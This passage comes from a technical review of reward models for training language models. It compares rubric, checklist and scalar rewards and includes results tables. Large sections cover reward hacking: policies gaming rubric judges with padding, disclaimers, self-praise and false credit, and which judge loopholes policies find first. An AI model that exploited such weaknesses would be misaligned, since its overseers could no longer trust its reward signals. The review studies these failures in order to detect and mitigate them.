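In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues analyse which reward errors matter. They measure an answer's quality by its percentile among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward is a function f of quality that may reorder the answers, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

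Two results follow from the formula for the trained policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, so every such reward moves the policy equally far. The policy's expected quality is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du,

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u. This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the reward. At β = 0.1, answers in the upper half of the reward scale get 99.3% of the weight.

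The table shows the formula's results for three rewards: a correct one, one that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

| β | KL divergence | Quality, correct reward | Quality, worse half reversed | Quality, better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.595 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.550 |

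The two faulty rewards have the same preference accuracy, 75%, because each misorders a random pair of the starting policy's answers only when both fall in the reversed half, which happens a quarter of the time. But at β = 0.1, training against one loses 0.002 of quality, while training against the other loses 0.305.

The last column also shows over-optimisation. The expected reward always equals the figure for the correct reward. Weakening the penalty from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore raises the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.95, while true quality falls from 0.63 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still gets close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

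The theorem applies to both scalar and rubric-based rewards. It assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, but real reward models score some answers higher for their length or formatting. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every kind of error, though it does explain where errors do the most harm.

### Rubrics and Bradley-Terry models on medical prompts

A weak policy rarely produces excellent answers, so a developer who wants a reward to rank such answers correctly has to get examples from a stronger model. These off-policy examples also differ in style from the policy's own answers, and a Bradley-Terry model may learn to reward that style. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric can describe what makes the stronger model's answers good without including their style.

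They tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts. For the scalar rewards, GPT-4.1 labelled a pair of answers to each prompt from the starting policy (on-policy), a pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro (off-policy), or both pairs, and they trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the labels. For the rubric-based rewards, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing strong answers, as in the earlier example of the girl with eye pain. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the policy's answers against the rubric.

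The win rate in the table is the share of new prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer over Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-8B is a stronger model with the same base. HealthBench scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 25.8% | 0.300 or 0.309 |
| Bradley-Terry, on-policy pairs | 26.8% | 0.304 |
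| Bradley-Terry, off-policy pairs | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics, first draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on one Gemini 2.5 Pro pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined on four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Rubric rewards can do worse than the alternatives. Training against the first-draft rubrics produced the lowest win rate of any trained policy, 5 points below training against the Bradley-Terry model with on-policy pairs and 4 points below plain imitation.

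In the most closely matched comparison of the two kinds of reward, which used a single Gemini 2.5 Pro pair per prompt, the refined rubrics led by about 4 points in win rate and 0.036 on HealthBench. This supports the argument about style. Adding off-policy pairs to on-policy ones raised the Bradley-Terry policy's win rate by 4 points but left its HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned surface features that GPT-4.1 favors from the extra pairs. Rubrics refined on four pairs gave almost the same win rate but a HealthBench score 0.03 higher.

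The team also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% for the first-draft rubrics to 49.2% for rubrics refined on four Gemini pairs. On pairs from the starting policy, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. This fits the theorem, since agreement improved more among good answers, and that improvement came with better policies. But the rubrics behind the best policy scored 47.9% on the stronger pairs, slightly less than the rubrics behind the second-best policy.

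Ties counted as errors, so these rubrics could score below 50% without being worse than guessing. If a quarter of the pairs tied, a score of 49.2% would mean that the rubrics were right on about two thirds of the rest. Refinement may have raised the score mainly by breaking ties.

In longer runs, policies trained on first drafts or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly on both measures. Those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer before declining. These runs compare only rubrics, so they don't show whether rubrics delay over-optimisation relative to a Bradley-Terry model. *RubricArmor* later used the *Chasing the Tail* method as a baseline on 2,000 general prompts, but it also compared only rubric methods. Policies do over-optimise rubric-based rewards. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward on HealthBench rose while the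 policy's answers met less of the rubric, according to three stronger judges.

### How much of the medical result is due to rubrics?

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference pairs and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that a policy wouldn't lose points because two models favoured different kinds of answer. Both kinds of reward benefit from this, but the rubrics benefit more. A preference label conveys at most one bit of information from GPT-4.1 about a case, whereas a rubric can state the diagnosis, the mechanism behind each symptom and the urgent next step. GPT-4.1-mini, which applied the rubrics, is probably also a more capable grader than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Part of the rubrics' lead therefore comes from medical knowledge transferred from larger models. A developer may want that transfer, but it isn't evidence that written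 criteria generalise better than learned scores. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a policy on GPT-4.1-mini's ratings without a rubric, which would have separated the effect of the rubric from that of the grader.

The scalar models trained for ten passes on only about 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 when both sources were combined. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, held-out accuracy peaked after one pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams trained good scalar models on off-policy answers with up to 20 million samples, but argue that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have that much data.

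Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much a shortage of pairs should matter. They assume that true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M preference pairs and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no training method can improve average quality by more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean on average, so the pairs can't point to anything better than that. Letting K grow far beyond ln(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

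The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 pairs. The best quality reached by best-of-n sampling rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of training pairs, and √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. √(ln M) rises from 2.9 at 5,000 pairs to 3.6 at 300,000 and 4.1 at 26 million, the number used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. More pairs would therefore probably have improved the medical Bradley-Terry models, but slowly.

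The proof treats any answer outside the pairs as unpredictable, but a real reward model extrapolates from similar answers. The tests used new prompts and answers from the same sources as the training data. Aouad and colleagues therefore describe how pairs limit training on familiar data, and pairs could limit it more on unfamiliar data.

The amount of training may also have favoured the rubrics. When a reward model is fitted to few pairs, policy quality starts to fall after less optimisation, but Zhang and colleagues used the same training configuration for both kinds of reward. If the policies trained on scalar rewards had already passed their peak quality, stopping earlier would have narrowed the gap.

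### Checklists with a control for the judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) includes the control that the medical experiment lacks. Four small Qwen 2.5 models answered 130,000 instructions taken from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, Qwen 2.5 72B read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned that list into a weighted checklist.

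The policy, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, then wrote two answers per instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model graded each answer on every checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 grades per item. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged its result with the judge's. The answer with the higher weighted total was labeled as chosen. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

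Early policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the team added one item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

As controls, Viswanathan and colleagues trained other copies of the policy on pairs chosen by the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, by the 8-billion-parameter scalar model ArmoRM, and by the same Qwen judge without a checklist. The judge without a checklist also averaged 25 grades for each answer. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that an answer meets. FollowBench adds as many as five constraints to a prompt, and its score here is the share of answers that meet all of them.

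| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
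| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Training against the large judge improved the policy on every benchmark when the judge used a checklist. Without a checklist, the same judge made the policy worse on every benchmark except Arena-Hard, so the judge's size can't explain the gain. The programs contributed a little. Without them, the checklist policy scored 73.8 on FollowBench, still 3.5 points above the policy trained on the judge's ratings with no checklist.

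One published example suggests why the plain judge did so badly. It gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. Skywork also separated those two, but a scalar model can strongly prefer one response over another because of a difference in wording. Skywork scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6.

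Training with checklists clearly beat training with the scalar models only on FollowBench. Its largest advantage there was on constraints that narrow the content of an answer, where the policy trained with checklists met every constraint in 66.4% of cases, compared with 60.0% for the starting policy and 52.8% for the one trained with Skywork. On IFEval, the checklist policy gained 1.3 points over the starting policy, but the researchers warn that small differences on that test are probably noise. Skywork did better on general chat, leading by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after the correction for length, and also leading on Arena-Hard. Both results make sense, since a checklist spells out the requirements that instruction-following tests check, while on AlpacaEval a judge picks the answer it likes better overall.

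As with the medical rubrics, the criteria worked better when their author had seen sample answers. The policy trained with checklists written from the instruction alone scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its starting score, and 72.8 on FollowBench.

Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for the DPO training. Averaging 5 grades per item instead of 25 cut grading time to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

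The study puts little pressure on either kind of reward, because both scored only answers from the starting policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't try new answers and learn which ones the reward overrates. The title's claim is therefore about choosing good training pairs. The study doesn't test which reward holds up better under the kind of optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

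In *OpenRubrics*, the Rubric-RM policy scored 83.0 on InFoBench, 1 point above the Skywork policy and 1 below the checklist policy. Liu and colleagues took their baseline results from this checklist study, so the comparison doesn't add independent evidence about Skywork.

### A scalar reward replaced during reinforcement learning

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report online reinforcement learning against a scalar reward model. They kept the same 235-billion-parameter starting policy and training prompts and changed only the reward.

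The judge is an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which follows a general written guide to good criteria. It lists how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2. The preference score is the weighted average of these scores. Comparing every pair in a group of answers would take too much computation, so the method picks one answer at random and compares the others with it. For requirements that a program can check, a program adds or subtracts points. A simpler version of the method grades each answer on its own.

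| Benchmark | Scalar reward | Rubrics, one answer at a time | Rubrics, answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

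The policy trained on comparisons between answers beat the scalar-trained policy by 2.9 points on average, but JudgeMark-v2 accounts for almost three quarters of that lead. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead was 1.0 point, and the policy graded one answer at a time was level with the scalar-trained one. The scalar-trained policy did better on EQ-Bench. The experiment used only one policy, and differences of less than a point could easily be noise. The gain on IFScale is more convincing, and it is consistent with the checklist study's finding that written criteria help most with explicit instructions.

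The rubric reward also took a lot of compute. Jia and colleagues ran the judge on 128 processors, and scoring took 45% of each training step. But they report only a small increase in total time over a scalar reward, because much of the scoring ran in parallel with other work.

They also compared the accuracy of their method and Skywork-Reward-V2 with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 underneath.

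| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Open Rubric System, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| Human preferences in Chinese | 76.4% | 73.5% |

The rubric judge was much better where answers are right or wrong and slightly worse at predicting people's preferences. Some of its lead may come from leaving out hard cases. The system declared a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the two answers, which happened for 15.1% of RM-Bench pairs. The 92.4% accuracy can't count those ties as errors, because it would then be at most 84.9%. A scalar model can't leave out pairs this way because it has to choose an answer in every one.

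### Why a more accurate reward can train a worse policy

Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist reward trained a better policy for following instructions than the scalar reward models ArmoRM and Skywork did, but it scored below both in most RewardBench categories. On reasoning, it scored 88.5%, compared with 97.3% for ArmoRM and 98.1% for Skywork. The gap was widest on safety, where it scored 71.4% and the scalar models scored 90.5% and 93.0%. On hard chat, its 80.7% fell between ArmoRM's 76.8% and Skywork's 89.9%.

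*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports the same pattern with a newer rubric judge. Skywork averaged 90.3% across three general benchmarks, and the rubric judge averaged 87.2%. Skywork scored higher on safety, with 95.7% against the judge's 82.8% on RewardBench and 96.7% against 72.4% on RewardBench 2. The rubric judge scored 18 points higher than Skywork on precise instructions.

Safety is probably a weak point of the checklist reward, because criteria drawn from a request describe what the user wants. If the request is harmful, an answer that complies can meet every criterion, while a refusal meets none. Skywork's training data, by contrast, included preference pairs about safety. The weakness did not affect the checklist policy's published results, because Viswanathan and colleagues had removed toxic conversations from the training prompts and none of the five benchmarks was about safety.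 It could matter a lot in a public chatbot, and they say their method does not replace safety training.

Two other details of the checklist study make benchmark accuracy an imperfect guide to usefulness in training. The researchers wrote the RewardBench checklists without sample answers from other models, a method that also trained worse policies. Errors on close pairs lower a benchmark score, but they mostly dropped out of training because DPO used only the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences.

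Online training inevitably produces close pairs, because answers sampled from one policy resemble each other far more than the two answers in a typical benchmark pair do. Jia and colleagues' judge declared ties on 6% to 20% of the pairs in their public benchmarks, but on about 30% of pairs at the start of training and 45% by step 70. A reward that is accurate on benchmark pairs may therefore give a policy little guidance about its own answers.

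A judge can also compare two answers directly on a benchmark but grade each one separately in training, as GRPO usually requires. The Gemini judge with GPT-4.1 Mini's rubrics averaged 71.3% in *OpenRubrics* with direct comparison, but only 42.1% in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) with separate grading, probably because of ties. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reduces ties by scoring each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false".

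Even a reward that orders every pair correctly can be a poor one to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer. The gradient of the expected reward for answer y's logit is

π(y)(r(y) − r̄),

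where r̄ is the average reward over the policy's answers. The length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. If a reward model gives the policy's typical answers scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy barely moves, however accurate the order.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that, for policies with one logit per answer, training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that misorders almost every pair of answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies trained on a less accurate reward with higher variance did better than policies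 trained on the true reward.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly offsets small gaps, but it also magnifies differences that are only noise.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers but nearly equal scores to a stronger policy's answers. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can therefore need different reward models. No benchmark with a fixed set of answers can detect this need.

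## How do rubric-based rewards fail?

A policy can raise a rubric-based reward without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. It can neglect something the rubric doesn't mention, or it can write answers that the judge wrongly marks as meeting the rubric. The first problem requires a better rubric, while the second requires a more accurate judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both judge and rubric failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers. The team attributed a failure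 to the judge when the panel applied the same rubric and rejected what the training judge had credited, and to the rubric when the panel's preference reversed without the rubric.

### What the rubric leaves out

The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics before and after training, on a scale from 1 to 7.

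| Quality | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the RubricHub prompts, the answers became almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share they met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add disclaimers without any information about the case.

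*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a prompt that asks only for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow. Two of its 16 criteria call for a brief, focused answer. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. A policy that meets most of these criteria will write more than the question needs.

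When the panel rated answers without rubrics, the judges still had written instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions probably widened the gap in favour of the starting model. No people rated these pairs. The instructions less easily explain the lower ratings for factual correctness, and Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training.

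The policy's score on HealthBench rose from 0.212 to 0.308, even though the panel rated its HealthBench answers slightly worse overall. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward content (76% of their weight). Many studies of rubric-based rewards use HealthBench to measure success, so their gains may partly come from answers that cover more points without being better overall.

A separate study of unsupported claims in long answers measured this trade-off directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a source document. They compared five rewards, including these three:

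- **Coverage only:** the reward depends on how many of the rubric's required and optional points the answer covers.
- **Support only:** the reward is 1 if the document or reliable general knowledge supports every factual sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mixture:** support counts for 50%, coverage for 40%, and beating an answer from the starting model for 10%.

In the table, "fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence. CL-bench grades answers against checklists, and the creative-writing score is the win rate against a fixed model. Neither test uses prompts that resemble the training prompts.

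| Model and reward | Fully supported | Coverage score | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
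| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Mixture | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The coverage reward cut Qwen's share of fully supported answers by more than half. This measure exaggerates the drop, because one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer, and answers had more than twice as many factual sentences after training. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be about 91% before training and 94% after. The average answer would still contain more unsupported sentences, about 2.3 instead of 1.5. This calculation is rough, since the scores average over four benchmarks, but it suggests that Qwen made more claims without becoming less accurate on each one.

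Rewarding only support caused the opposite failure. The policies avoided unsupported claims by saying less, and they did worse on both unfamiliar tests.

The coverage reward gave Qwen its best results on the creative writing test and CL-bench, while the mixture was narrowly ahead for the DeepSeek model. Creative writing needs little factual support, and CL-bench uses checklists much like those in training, so neither test would reveal much of the damage. A reward that ignores support could be reasonable for training a story-writing model, but not a medical assistant.

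### What the judge gets wrong

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the training judge's errors as the share of its newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

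This share could rise even if hacking did not, because once a policy starts running out of real improvements, most of the new credits it earns are false. But HealthBench scores also suggest that hacking increased. The score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

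On fixed answers from older models, the weak judge was not much worse than the other judges. Its macro-F1 against medical and science experts was 76 and 75, compared with 80 for the stronger judge and 79 to 81 for the panel members. This gap of 4 to 6 points grew much larger once a policy was optimised against the weak judge. The panel members' agreement with experts was also imperfect, so the panel's verdicts are a useful reference but not the truth.

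GPT-5.4 described the error in each of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting criteria with several parts might prevent many of these errors, though the team did not test this.

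The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers y, and calculated the average per token of

ln π(y | prompt) − ln π(y | prompt and rubric).

This measure is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to give the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. Because the measure treats answers written with the rubric as the target, it can't detect harm from something the rubric omits.

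The untrained policy could already write answers that met most of the criteria. With the medical rubric in its prompt, it received 0.75 of the available reward from the panel. Without the rubric, it received 0.25, and training with the weak judge raised that share to 0.38 at best.

### Which weaknesses does a policy find?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

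score = true quality + bias + noise.

In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while the average true quality stalls or falls. Nobody can observe bias and true quality separately in an ordinary judge's score, so the team added a known bias. A second judge added 0.5 to the first judge's score whenever it found one chosen feature. The team used the first judge's score without this addition to measure true quality.

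The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, trained in eight settings, with four features on each of two datasets. Hacking occurred in six of the settings. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
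|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner the more strongly it correlated with good answers. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including features unrelated to its quality. Bradley-Terry models learn to reward length from preference pairs in a similar way.

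Once hacking had begun, a feature spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. When asked directly, the starting model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread more slowly.

Exploiting the bias made the policy less capable. Training without the added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores did not reliably reflect this decline. After training on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias, perhaps because the benchmark's LLM judge also favoured self-praise.

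The added bias is cruder than a real one because it is a single, large yes/no bonus. It is large given that the team counted any answer with an original score above 0.5 as a success. However, the policy found the features in the same order when the team varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* whether developers can predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. Before training, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The highest product identified the first exploited weakness in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in only six. A judge's worst flaw may therefore do no harm if the policy never produces the answers that trigger it.

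Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. On these prompts, often only a few answers in a group receive a reward, so GRPO gives a wrongly accepted answer about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt.

The evidence for the prediction is narrow. Lyu and colleagues used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, and the judge compared answers with a known result instead of a rubric. The policy almost never produced the bad answers naturally, so the team first fine-tuned it to produce some. The method also covers only weaknesses that the developer has thought to list.

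### Changing the rubric during training

A policy that finds a shortcut for meeting a criterion earns the same credit for it at every training step. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by dropping a random part of each rubric at every step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt in that step on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical policies on the hard part of HealthBench and the science policies on 368 unseen questions from ResearchQA. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The gold judge costs 20 times as much, so developers don't usually train with it.

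Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 points to 44. On science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. The gold score rises and falls in the same way in reward over-optimisation with scalar models. A training judge that was too generous by a fixed amount would not produce this pattern, because its score would fall along with the gold score.

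The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun.

| Policy | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
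| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout raised scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the table's figures come from a single training run, but when the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, the second run scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size.

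Even there, dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The two 8-billion-parameter science policies trained with dropout still fell 16 and 18 points from their peaks, which were only about 2 points higher than without dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a gold judge would gain much more from stopping training at the peak than from dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

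Many rubrics state the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. This beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain comes from comparing grouped dropout with the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs. The stronger run scored slightly higher than grouped dropout.

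### How much depends on the choice of judge?

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained models ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. The gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

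Training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, produced a worse policy here (0.322) than training with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favored its own policy, but a judge from another model family produced a similar ranking. The result may also reflect a difference between tasks, since a judge can be good at checking criteria one by one but worse at giving an overall rating, or the reverse.

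Training also lengthened the answers, by an amount that depended on the judge. On a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, average length grew from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average length from about 3,900 characters to 1,800 and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, so much of the extra text was evidently unnecessary.

Averaging two judges did not help. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 together trained a policy that scored 0.307, between their separate results of 0.296 and 0.338. Liu and colleagues did better with two changes. They read each judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 and gave it the weight

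1 / (1 + variance of its rating),

so that a judge torn between 2 and 5 counts for less than one sure of 4. They also ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, by giving them the average reward of the rest of the group. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the combination scored 0.364 on HealthBench and 0.412 on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond result is not significantly better than the best single judge's 0.406.

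The HealthBench lead of 2.5 points is also uncertain, because the reported confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring no answers gave a score of 0.314, ignoring the 2% with the most disagreement gave 0.273, and ignoring 5% gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason for 2% to be the worst, so differences of several points may come from chance variation between training runs. The differences between the five judges may also be due to chance.

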